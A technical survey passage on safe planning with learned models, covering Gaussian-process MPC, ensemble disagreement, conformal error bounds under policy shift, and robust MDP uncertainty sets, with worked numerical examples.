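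Planning with sampled functions can be much less pessimistic than taking the worst case afresh at every step, because the true function doesn't change during a run and neither does each sampled function. Only the small remainder ε compounds, not the whole uncertainty. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method with the same advantage, but did not give the number of samples needed. Its safety theorem covered every function inside the Gaussian process band, while its algorithm planned for a finite number of them.

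The 2025 controller also discards samples as it runs. After each real step, it compares each sampled function's new predictions with its old ones and removes any function whose predictions have shifted further than those of an ε-close function could. Discarding samples makes later plans less cautious and is part of the proof that, if the controller can find a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step with probability at least 1 − δ.

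### The car and the pendulum

Prajapat and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a car made an evasive lane change over 51 steps of 0.06 seconds. The Gaussian processes used 45 noise-free records of how heading and steering angle affect the motion. The researchers computed the region the car might reach with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples at 99% confidence. The region narrowed as the number of samples grew, and with enough samples it fitted inside the track. An older method, which wraps the possible states in an ellipsoid at each step, produced regions that grew exponentially. They were extremely conservative within 14 steps and too large to compute over longer horizons.

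The researchers computed the steering commands from the true dynamics, so the comparison shows how tightly each method can enclose a given manoeuvre, not whether a planner could have found it. Twenty million samples would also be a heavy computational load for a controller that has to replan at every step.

In the second test, which did include planning, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding a speed limit, using 36 records, a tolerance of 0.002 and a confidence level of 99.9%. It needed only 70 samples, which implies that about one draw in eleven was close enough to the truth. The pendulum came to rest upright and stayed within its limits. One iteration of the optimiser took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, but the simulated pendulum moved in steps of 15 milliseconds, so this implementation would be too slow to control a real pendulum with the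 same time step.

In both tests the researchers estimated φ empirically, by counting how many posterior samples fell within ε of the mean. This is a sensible way to get a usable number because the theoretical limits on φ contain unspecified constants. But the estimate has its own error, which the stated confidence levels of 99% and 99.9% don't account for. The tests are therefore better evidence that the method is practical than that those exact levels are correct.

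### Ensembles of neural networks

Planners with neural models usually have far fewer candidates, perhaps five or seven networks trained from different random starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, defines the disagreement of M networks f₁, …, f_M with mean prediction μ as

u(s,a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s,a) − μ(s,a)‖²

A planner can use the worst-case prediction among the networks, or subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the reward so that the policy avoids places where they differ.

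Five networks would be a very small sample even if the scenario premise held. If a fixed policy succeeds in all five, then with 99% confidence, at most 60% of such networks would make it fail. The premise is also doubtful, because nothing in the training makes the true system a random draw from the networks this procedure produces.

Disagreement also misses any error that the members share. If f is the true next state, then

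average of ‖f_m − f‖² = ‖μ − f‖² + u

Suppose three networks predict 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 mm of wear and the true value is 3.0. Their average squared error is 0.257, of which 0.007 comes from their disagreement. The remaining 0.25 is the squared error of their mean, and comparing the networks cannot reveal it. Networks can share errors because they have the same training data and architecture and tend to extrapolate in the same way. In the earlier dose example, five straight lines fitted to different parts of the data would agree almost perfectly on a best dose of 1, and all would be wrong.

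Using disagreement among models to measure error therefore requires assuming that they tend to give different reward predictions where the data are uninformative and similar ones where the data are sufficient. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. It is plausible, and researchers can test it wherever they can run the true environment.

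*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) is the standard early test. It compared several uncertainty measures with the true prediction error on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. One measure was the largest difference between any two models' predictions. On data collected by other policies, its rank correlation with the error was 0.79 for HalfCheetah and 0.77 for Hopper, where 1 would mean it ranked all the errors correctly.

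Lu and colleagues then trained policies inside the learned model with no penalty, and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed these policies' actions in the true simulator. The correlation fell to 0.58 for HalfCheetah but stayed at 0.75 for Hopper. So for HalfCheetah, disagreement was a poorer guide in the situations where planning most depends on it. Adding networks didn't reliably help, since the best number of networks depended on the robot, the data and the measure.

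*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) is more favourable, stating that uncertainty estimates of this kind typically correlate highly with prediction error away from the data. Newer measurements suggest that the correlation depends on how far the actions depart from the data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied five networks that predict how the image features of a simulated Cheetah will change. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

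Disagreement did better in a further test by Vakalis, which used two other types of model and varied how unfamiliar the situations were. The correlations there were 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data had improved the ranking for the original five networks, but the same formula made the ranking slightly worse for both other types.

A high rank correlation doesn't provide an error bound, because a measure can rank errors correctly and still misestimate their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this in a published model of a four-legged robot, where the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.90 over 100 predicted steps. If the spread between the networks were an accurate standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68% of errors would fall within one spread of the mean prediction, but only 4.6%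 did. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the spread by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 over 100 steps, so no single multiplier could correct it.

Singh identified two causes in the design. The five networks shared 89% of their parameters, so they could differ only in how they read the same internal state. The software also fed the average prediction back to every member after each step, which kept their trajectories from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one spread rose from 4.6% to 33%.

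To test the effect of sharing, Singh trained new ensembles and scored them on recordings they had not seen, again letting each member continue from its own predictions. With five networks that shared some structure, 42% of errors fell within one spread, compared with 48% for three fully separate networks. Separate training helped, but the spreads of both ensembles were still too small for their errors. The data came from one robot with one gait. Singh also trained no policy, so the study doesn't show how much return a planner would lose by relying on these spreads.

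## Do errors measured on past data bound the errors a new policy will meet?

Comparing an ensemble's predictions with outcomes held out of its training can correct a spread that is too small. *Conformal prediction* uses this comparison to compute an error bound that holds with a stated probability, however inaccurate the model is. But the bound holds only for new data that resemble the data used in the comparison, and a planner that acts on the model usually produces data that don't.

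### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model predicts how worn a machine will be the next morning. The operator keeps 19 randomly chosen records out of the training data and computes the model's error on each. If the 18th smallest error is 0.12 mm, the error on a new record will be at most 0.12 mm with probability at least 90%.

The proof only counts ranks. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the old errors and itself. With probability 18/20 it ranks 18th or lower, and then it can't exceed the 18th smallest of the other 19. In general, with n held-out errors, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

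k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

If k is larger than n, there is no finite threshold. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 records and a 99% bound at least 99.

The argument requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The errors are exchangeable if the records are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution and the operator fixed the model before looking at the held-out records.

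The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. An unusually easy set gives a threshold that is too low. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the distribution of the coverage from a single set when the records are independent. With 19 errors and a 90% target, there is a 5% chance that the threshold covers about 77% of new records or fewer. With 1,000 errors and a 99% target, the corresponding figure is 98.4%.

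### What the threshold leaves out

A robust guarantee requires a set that contains the true model. Conformal prediction supplies a region that usually contains the next outcome, which can be much weaker. Suppose servicing a machine breaks it 5% of the time. The region "good or worn" then contains the next state with probability 95%, which exceeds a 90% target. A planner that treats this region as a list of everything that can happen will ignore breaks.

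The coverage is also an average over states. Suppose a logbook covers 10,000 days, 9,900 at normal speed and 100 at high speed. The model is a simple curve with an error of 0.01 mm on every normal-speed day and 1 mm on every high-speed day. The average error is about 0.02 mm. The 95% conformal threshold is 0.01 mm, and it covers 99% of days like those in the logbook.

Now suppose that the model underestimates wear at high speed. The planner then predicts faster production with almost no extra wear, so it runs the machine at high speed every day. The error is now 1 mm every day, 50 times the logbook average, and coverage falls from 99% to zero. If the model had overestimated the wear, the planner would have avoided high speed and would not have encountered the error. Planning favours policies whose results the model overestimates, just as choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours those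 that are too high. The new policy therefore tends to operate where the old average is most misleading. Collecting more records in the same proportions would change neither the logbook average nor the error under the new policy.

### The coverage ratio

Theorists of offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset without further trials, measure this change with a *coverage ratio*, also called a concentrability coefficient. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the data that comes from taking action a in state s, and let d(s,a) be the share of its time that the new policy will spend there. The ratio is

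C = max d(s,a) / μ(s,a), over all states and actions

If e(s,a) is the model's error, then

average error under the new policy = Σ μ(s,a) · [d(s,a)/μ(s,a)] · e(s,a) ≤ C × average error in the data

In the example, high speed accounts for 1% of the data and all of the new policy's time, so C is 100. The bound on the new average error is 100 × 0.0199 mm, or 1.99 mm, about twice the true value. The bound is loose because the factor of 100 also applies to errors at normal speed, where the new policy never operates.

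The same calculation applies to failures of coverage. If errors on new records like the old ones exceed the threshold with probability δ, errors on the new policy's records exceed it with probability at most Cδ. To keep this bound at 5% when C is 100, the operator must set δ to 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 held-out records. In the two-speed logbook, the threshold then rises to the correct value, 1 mm. The inequality holds for every policy whose ratio is at most C, so it also applies to a policy that the planner chose after seeing the errors.

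C is hard to find because the states that a new policy will visit depend on the true model, which the planner doesn't know. If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, C is infinite. Limiting how far the policy departs from the old one in each state helps less over long sequences, because the ratios multiply from step to step, like the weights on logged returns described earlier. A limit of 1.1 for each action allows a ratio of 117 for a sequence of 50 actions.

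A planner doesn't need good data on every policy, though. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for pessimistic planners, which penalise policies where data are scarce. If the data cover the best policy, the planner's shortfall from it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. The penalty keeps the planner from choosing a poorly covered policy whose estimated value is too high.

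UNIQ tries to set this pessimism separately for each state. It trains several networks to estimate the value of each state. On a held-out fifth of the data, it measures the gap between a state's estimated value and the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. It then divides the networks' disagreement at each state by the conformal threshold for this gap, and uses a more cautious value where the result is large.

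The theorem behind UNIQ covers only the inconsistency on new records from the same dataset. Extending it to disagreement relies on the argument that inconsistency and disagreement both tend to be large where data are scarce. But one can easily be large without the other, since in a random environment even perfectly correct values are inconsistent with individual outcomes. Upadhyay therefore calls the threshold a scale factor and doesn't claim a guarantee for each state. UNIQ also doesn't adjust the held-out errors for the states that the new policy will visit.

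On nine simulated-robot datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it builds on, which applies the same caution everywhere. EDAC, which needs about ten times as much memory, averaged 92.9. Removing the calibration lowered UNIQ's average on four of the datasets from 59.4 to 45.2, but that test used a single random seed. On one dataset, the full method scored 59.3 in that test and 101.6 in the main results, so the comparison is only rough evidence for calibration. Upadhyay also had to set the weight of a further penalty separately for each task. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the score on one dataset from 45.4 to 54.9 but lowered it on another from 58.1 to 13.7.

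### Errors over many steps

A threshold that covers the error on 95% of single steps gives little protection over a long run. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps is 92%. By the union bound, a failure probability of 0.001 per step is enough to cover all 50 steps with 95% probability, but this requires at least 999 held-out records. If the new policy also has a coverage ratio of 100 at each step, the requirement rises to 99,999 records.

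Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division by 50. The operator records the largest error in each held-out run and takes the conformal threshold of these maxima. If the largest error in a new run is below the threshold, so are all its other errors. Nineteen held-out runs are enough for a 95% bound. The threshold is higher than a single-step threshold, but the bound holds even if errors within a run depend on one another. The runs must still be exchangeable, so a new policy can invalidate this bound too.

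Seo and Bajcsy use this procedure in LUCID, a method for robots that plan with a *latent world model*, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. LUCID's uncertainty set contains the distributions over next latent states that lie within a certain relative entropy of the prediction, and it excludes latent states too unlike those in the training data. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by calibrating on held-out runs. One network then searches for the worst case in the set, while another learns actions that remain safe in that case.

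Seo and Bajcsy prove that the worst-case safety value over the set never exceeds the value under any model in the set. This is the two-line robust guarantee again. They note that the theorem assumes perfect coverage, while calibration provides coverage only with some average probability. They also warn that coverage may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves simulated runs away from the calibration data. In practice, the networks only approximate the worst case, and penalties discourage but do not prevent them from leaving the set.

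The experiments support the calibrated radius as a practical choice. In one simulation, a car had to avoid an obstacle while unseen disturbances pushed it off course. Seo and Bajcsy calibrated the set on 1,000 runs at a 99% target, then compared the result with sets of half and twice the radius:

| Radius | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
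| Calibrated radius | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |

Half of the test runs would have failed under the worst disturbance. With a safety filter based on the model's average prediction, 21.8% failed, compared with 2.1% with LUCID. The training runs used random actions, which probably covered this small environment well, so the test did little to challenge the assumption of exchangeability. On a real robot arm that served fried eggs, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Calibration on the arm used 50 runs, too few to guarantee a failure probability below 1/51, or about 2%, even for runs like those 50. Both tests showed fewer failures, but neither establishes that the set kept its stated coverage under the new policy.

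### Reweighting the old errors

If the planner knows how the new distribution differs from the old one, it can correct the threshold. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes the standard method, which weights the held-out errors by the ratio of new to old probability, as Thomas and colleagues did with logged returns. The threshold is a quantile of the weighted errors, with a share of the weight reserved for the new record. In the two-speed example, each normal day gets a weight of 0 and each fast day a weight of 100. The corrected threshold is 1 mm, but it uses only 100 of the 10,000 records. With ten fast days instead of 100, the reserved share would be 1/11, and no finite threshold could guarantee a failure probability below about 9%.

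Simple weights of this kind are valid for a policy fixed independently of the held-out errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers the case where the distribution of the next input depends on the data, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends this to an agent that repeatedly chooses its own data. The exact weights depend on the probability of each possible ordering of the records under the sequence of policies. Twenty records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so practical methods approximate the weights. Both papers assume that the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same.

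Even when the weights are correct, a planner that uses the resulting regions to pick a policy introduces a further dependence on the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. The method starts from a policy already known to be safe enough and caps how many times more likely the new policy can be to take any given action. With a cap of five, the new policy's expected loss is at most five times that of the safe policy. The algorithm starts with the smallest cap and raises it as long as the reweighted loss on past data, plus an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next case, stays within the user's limit.

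With exact weights, the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the user's limit, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. For α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.069. Prinster and colleagues tested the method with approximate weights on a small language model that proposed sequences for a synthetic design problem. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%, while the calibrated caps kept it under control. Loose limits, above 60%, even improved the search slightly, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

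This guarantee assumes that the situations the policy faces keep coming from the same distribution. That is reasonable for separate questions to a chatbot, but not for a machine operator, whose action today changes the state tomorrow. Treating a whole run as one action would restore the assumption, but the ratios would then multiply over the run.

A procedure can also keep its expected loss below the limit and still sometimes choose a bad policy. For example, if a procedure chooses a harmless policy nine times in ten and a policy with a 50% violation rate otherwise, its expected violation rate is only 5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α. Its margin covers the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidate policies, so the margin remains valid whichever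 policy is chosen. The method estimates this margin by repeatedly perturbing the data at random, and the guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the number of rounds grows.

### Recalibrating, or staying where the model works

Reweighting fails if the environment reacts to the policy. Pedestrians may behave differently around a more assertive car, so old records would be misleading even in identical traffic. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) recalibrates in every episode with data collected under the current policy. It then widens the resulting error bound to allow for the next policy change, because there are no data on a new policy until it has been run. Smaller updates need less widening but more rounds of data collection. Once the policy stops changing, the planner measures the same errors that the policy meets.

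A planner can also avoid regions where the model may be unreliable. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do this with an algorithm called Dyna-SAuR. It uses an ensemble to estimate the uncertainty due to lack of data, and treats the model as sufficiently certain where that estimate is below a threshold. Inside the model, it trains a safety filter that replaces any action likely to lead to a failure or out of the certain region. The filtered policy then collects real data, which improve the model and enlarge the region for the next round.

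Eisele and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected time before the filtered policy fails or leaves the certain region. The filter earns 1 for each step inside the region and a large penalty for leaving it, so its value at γ = 0.99 lies between −100 and 100. A true value of 90 implies an expected time of at least 298 steps. This bound is for the learned model, and it applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate throughout the certain region.

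The evidence for that accuracy is empirical. Eisele and colleagues compared five successive models with the true simulator on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They used two grids of 6,561 states and tried 32 actions in each state. Every prediction inside the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01. The grids were two-dimensional slices of a four-dimensional state space, so they left most combinations of position, angle and velocity unchecked.

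Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run on the cart task. On that task and a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods. On the cart task, it also learned to reach a goal far from its initial data, so staying where the model is certain did not confine it to old behaviour. But it needed enough initial data, which was 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected these steps without safety constraints and did not include them in the failure counts.

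## Where are the bounds looser than they need to be?

A lower bound with 95% confidence may fail one time in twenty. If it never fails, it is lower than it needs to be, and people who rely on it may reject a good enough policy. When Petrik and Russell tested robust planning on two complete decision processes, at confidence levels of 95% and 90%, none of the bounds failed in any run. Some of this excess caution comes from how the proofs work, and a planner can remove it without collecting more data.

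### Protecting every value function at once

The formula for the L1 radius contains a factor of 2^S because its derivation guards against errors in every subset of the states. But the robust update uses the ball only to limit the expected value of the next state. Suppose the *value function* v, the list of what each state is worth, were fixed before the data arrived. The value of the next state would then be an ordinary bounded random quantity, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply to its average directly. If D is the gap between the best and worst values, the two margins are

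for one fixed v: D √( ln(SA/δ) / 2n )

for the L1 ball: D √( ln(SA·2^S/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 11.3 in the first formula and 704 in the second. The margin for one fixed value function is therefore 7.9 times smaller, a reduction that would otherwise require 62 times as much data. With 1,000 records per pair, the margin falls from 59% to 7.5% of D. In the ten-state problem used earlier, it shrinks only by a factor of 1.4.

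However, a planner computes its value function from the same records that it averages, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Suppose that 1,000 next states are equally likely and the planner has 1,000 records. About 37% of the states will be missing from the records. A cautious planner might value the states it has seen at 1 and the others at 0. The expected value of the next state is then 1 under the learned model, but the true figure is about 0.63. The error of 0.37 is five times the margin of 0.075.

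One repair is to split the sample. The planner uses half the records to choose a policy and a value function, and then fixes both. It uses the other half to check that each state's value is at most the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the margin. If every state passes, the values are lower bounds on the true returns with probability at least 1 − δ. If some states fail, the worst by ε, subtracting ε/(1 − γ) from every value restores the guarantee. Because the policy is fixed before the check, the union bound covers only one action per state. In the 1,000-state problem, with 500 records per pair left for the check, the margin is 10% of D, still about a sixth of the L1 margin from all 1,000 records.

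Splitting is unnecessary if the planner knows the order of the states' values in advance, as it might when the states describe a machine's wear or a shop's stock. Petrik and Russell prove that the planner then needs to guard only against errors in the best state, the best two states, the best three, and so on. This reduces the logarithm from 704 to 18, but the planner must ensure that its value function respects the assumed order.

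### Directions that affect the return

The tightest lower bound on a policy's return is a percentile of that return. The *percentile criterion* looks for the policy π and the highest number y that satisfy

Pr( R(π, P) ≥ y, given the data ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is a draw from the posterior. Optimising this criterion is NP-hard, so planners use robust MDPs as an approximation. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, bound the cost of doing so. The robust value falls short of the best possible y by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest *span* of any ball in the set, which is the greatest difference in expected value between two models in that ball. Its volume matters much less.

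One of their examples has three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Its posterior is what a planner with a uniform prior would hold after seeing the first two outcomes nine times each and the third never. With 80% probability, the third outcome's chance is below 0.08, so the expected reward is at least 0.15.

An L1 ball that contains 80% of this posterior needs a radius of about 0.3. Most of that radius allows for uncertainty about how the probability divides between the first two outcomes, which give the same reward. But in the worst model in the ball, the whole radius goes toward raising the probability of the third outcome to about 0.2, and the guaranteed reward falls to about zero. Behzadian and colleagues therefore weight the errors, which makes the ball narrower in directions that affect the return and wider in the others.

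Russel and colleagues measured the gain in the RiverSwim tests described earlier. The unweighted Hoeffding ball guaranteed a return of 490 at 95% confidence. An L1 ball sized from the posterior guaranteed 2,278 without weights and 21,591 with them. A Bayesian planner can also learn the weights from the same records without invalidating the confidence level, because a Bayesian probability is conditional on those records.

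### Sets that need not contain the true model

For the same reason, a Bayesian planner can compute its value function from all the data and then treat it as fixed, which leaves the true model as the only random quantity. Petrik and Russell use this to compare three kinds of set.

The *Hoeffding set* is the L1 ball derived from counts. The *Bayesian credible set* is an L1 ball around the posterior mean. To find its radius, the planner draws many models from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the mean and leaves out the furthest fraction δ/(SA). *RSVF*, short for "robustification with sensible value functions", requires only that the worst case in the set be safe for the value function the planner ends up using.

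The ten recorded services show the difference. Suppose the next states are worth 100, 50 and 0, the prior is uniform, and the bound for servicing is allowed a 2.5% probability of failure. The Hoeffding ball guarantees an expected value of 8 for the next state. The credible ball has a radius of about 0.64 and guarantees about 25. But under the posterior, the expected value is above roughly 35 with probability 97.5%. Any set whose lowest expected value is 35 or less is therefore safe for these values, even a set containing a single model that is almost certainly not the true one.

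The difficulty is that the value function depends on the set and the set depends on the value function. RSVF deals with this by repetition:

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function. For each state and action, use posterior draws to find the level that the expected next value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
2. Find the smallest L1 ball, with its centre anywhere, that reaches down to that level for every value function on the list.
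3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If they are also safe for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add that function to the list, find its levels and return to step 2.

The loop may never finish, in which case the planner can use credible sets for the pairs that still fail the check.

Petrik and Russell first tested a single step to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, on 200 simulated datasets of each size. At the 95% target, the Hoeffding and credible sets never overstated the true value, while RSVF overstated it about 5% of the time, as the target allows. The plain estimate, which uses the posterior mean with no margin, was the tightest but offered no meaningful safety.

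The complete decision processes were RiverSwim and a model of a growing population that a manager can treat. On RiverSwim, the credible sets were only slightly tighter than the Hoeffding sets because the prior carried little information, while RSVF was much tighter. On the population model, prior knowledge of how populations grow helped the credible sets, and RSVF did better still. RSVF's bounds on a similar population model were tighter by almost a factor of two in an earlier version of the work, Russel and Petrik (2018), *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*.

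Even so, the violation rate was 0% for every robust method on both processes. Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining slack to the union bound across states, the approximate construction of each set, and rectangularity. The experiments had even shrunk the Hoeffding sets by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible, which gives up their guarantee.

The Bayesian methods depend on the prior, and the one-step tests favored them because Petrik and Russell generated the true models from the same prior that the methods used. A real operator can't be sure the prior is accurate. With a misleading prior, such as the earlier one based on a newer type of machine, RSVF could give a lower bound that is too high and still assign it high confidence.

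Computation also limits these methods. With 4,000 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, each pair is allowed a failure probability of one in 80,000. The experiments used 1,000 posterior draws per pair, which would be far too few to estimate such an extreme quantile.

### Every estimate at its worst together

A rectangular set allows the worst model for every state and action at the same time, and the planner optimizes for that case even when it is very unlikely. If a policy depends on 20 independent estimates, the chance that all of them are in their worst 5% is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶.

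Suppose a return is the sum of 20 estimated quantities whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The planner wants a 95% lower bound on the total, and can subtract any of these margins:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Put each quantity at its own lower limit, with a union bound | 56 |
| Take the worst point of an ellipsoid that contains all 20 true values | 25 |
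| Use the 5th percentile of the total itself | 7.4 |

The ellipsoid excludes cases in which many errors are large at once. The percentile is smaller still because it covers only this total, so the planner must choose the total independently of the errors. These smaller margins also depend on the errors being independent of each other. If all 20 errors had one common cause and always moved together, the correct margin would be 33, and a rectangular set would be much less wasteful.

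Rectangular sets can also combine contradictory assumptions. Suppose a policy visits two states once each. The first gives a reward of 10 with probability p and the second gives a reward of 10 with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected total is 10 whatever p is. A rectangular set allows p = 0.3 in the first state and p = 0.7 in the second, so the guaranteed expected total is only 6.

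A planner could avoid this by using a set that links the states, but then a model that is worst for one state may be favourable for another. The planner has to consider all the states together, which is why such sets lead to the NP-hard problems mentioned earlier.

The best policy may also depend on where the process starts. In an example from Grand-Clément, one unknown parameter governs the transitions out of two states, and the value that is worst in one state is best in the other. No policy is optimal both when the process starts in the second state and when it is equally likely to start in either. So the planner can't compute one table of state values and read the best action for every situation from it, as it can with a rectangular set.

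### Parameters that several states share

If a known formula links the states, a planner can use it to shrink the set and still solve a rectangular problem. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The engineers know the coefficients v₁ and v₂ for every position but not the channels' reliabilities, θ₁ and θ₂.

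The usual method computes a separate interval for each transition probability. Schnitzer and colleagues turn every interval from l to u into a constraint on the reliabilities:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

They keep only the reliabilities that satisfy all the constraints. If every interval is correct, the remaining region contains the true reliabilities, so it has the same overall confidence level as the intervals. It can also narrow the estimate for a position the rover has never visited.

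The resulting set of models is not rectangular, so they enlarge it. In the tightest version, the worst-case reliabilities can differ between states, provided they all come from the region. Another version needs less computation. It finds the lowest and highest values of each distinct formula over the region, then plans with those intervals. Both enlarged sets contain every model in the original set, so the guarantee still holds.

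Schnitzer and colleagues compared the version that needs less computation with separate intervals on the same 100,000 simulated runs at 99.9% confidence. The separate intervals were already based on pooled records for transitions with identical formulas. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the value of the true model's optimal policy.

| Problem | Separate intervals | Shared parameters |
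|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 191,868 states | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, 5,463 states | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game, 13,500 states | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

For the rover, separate intervals gave no guarantee for a policy with a true success probability of about 0.5. The shared-parameter method guaranteed a success probability of 0.488 and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The tightest version did not finish this problem within two hours. In smaller problems where the learner gathered its own data, the tightest version reached the same guarantee with up to about ten times fewer runs.

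The tightness of the bounds depends on how a planner simplifies the region. Schnitzer and colleagues also tried computing a separate range for each parameter, which discards the links between parameters. On the Engagement benchmark, this gave bounds of 16.6 and 5,422, far worse than the 38.4 and 49.3 from separate intervals.

These gains depend on the formulas being right. If they are, the probability that no reliabilities satisfy all the constraints is at most δ. So if none do, the planner has evidence against its formulas and can go back to the separate intervals. But some reliabilities may satisfy the constraints even if the formulas are wrong, and the planner would then get a narrow range with no warning that the range is wrong.

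### Rare events and variance

Bernstein's inequality, introduced earlier, removes some of Hoeffding's slack on rare events by using the variance σ². For an event that either happens or doesn't, its one-sided margin is

√( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / 3n

Suppose a fault has a true probability of 0.001, and the operator has 10,000 records and sets δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0122, twelve times the probability, while Bernstein's gives 0.00087. The operator would need about two million records to get a margin that small from Hoeffding's inequality. If the operator has to estimate the variance from the same records, a standard version of Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of about 0.0017, which is about a seventh of Hoeffding's.

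For ten services and a break probability of 0.3, the second term makes Bernstein's margin 0.45, wider than Hoeffding's 0.39. Russel and colleagues saw a similar reversal on RiverSwim at 50% confidence, where the guarantee from weighted L1 balls was 1,392 with Hoeffding's inequality and 721 with Bernstein's.

### Smaller sets for offline learning

Wang, Xiong and Zou (2024), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use both the variance and a set that need not contain the true model. They ask how many records a robust planner needs to come within ε of a comparison policy, such as the best one. Let C be the coverage ratio for that policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is

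S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) with a set that contains the true model

SC / ((1 − γ)³ε²) with their smaller, value-based set

The second expression matches a proven lower bound for all methods. With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is 100,000 times smaller than the first.

The proof divides the planner's shortfall into two parts: the comparison policy's true value minus the robust value, and the robust value minus the chosen policy's true value. A set that contains the true model keeps the second part at or below zero, but its size makes the first part large. Wang and colleagues let the second part be slightly positive to get a tighter bound on the total.

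They define the set with the *chi-square divergence*, which averages the squared relative differences between two probability distributions. The worst model in a chi-square ball of radius ρ lowers the expected value by at most √ρ times the standard deviation of the next state's value. The margin therefore shrinks when the next state's value varies little, like the margin from Bernstein's inequality.

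The theorem guarantees that the policy is nearly as good as the comparison policy, but it doesn't give a lower bound on the return. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their robust value may exceed the true value, so an operator who must promise a minimum return still needs another method.

The result also describes large datasets better than small ones. The formula for ρ is 48 ln(4SAN/((1 − γ)δ))/n, where N is the total number of records. In the ten-state problem, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records per pair, ρ is about 1. If the next state is equally likely to be the best or the worst, a ball of this size allows the expected value to fall to the value of the worst state, a drop of half the gap between the two. The ordinary L1 ball allows a drop of only 8% of the gap. The theorem also requires a minimum amount of data, and this minimum grows rapidly if some state-action pair is very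 rare in the records.

### What only more data can remove

Wang and colleagues match a lower limit that applies to every method. Better proofs removed the extra factor of S/(1 − γ), but no proof can change how the number of records needed grows in the hardest problems, where halving ε takes four times as many and doubling the number of states takes twice as many.

The three breaks in ten services show the same division on a smaller scale. If the bound for servicing may fail with probability 2.5%, the L1 ball allows a break probability of up to 0.84. From the same ten services, Hoeffding's inequality applied to breaks alone lowers the limit to 0.73, and the exact binomial calculation lowers it to 0.65.

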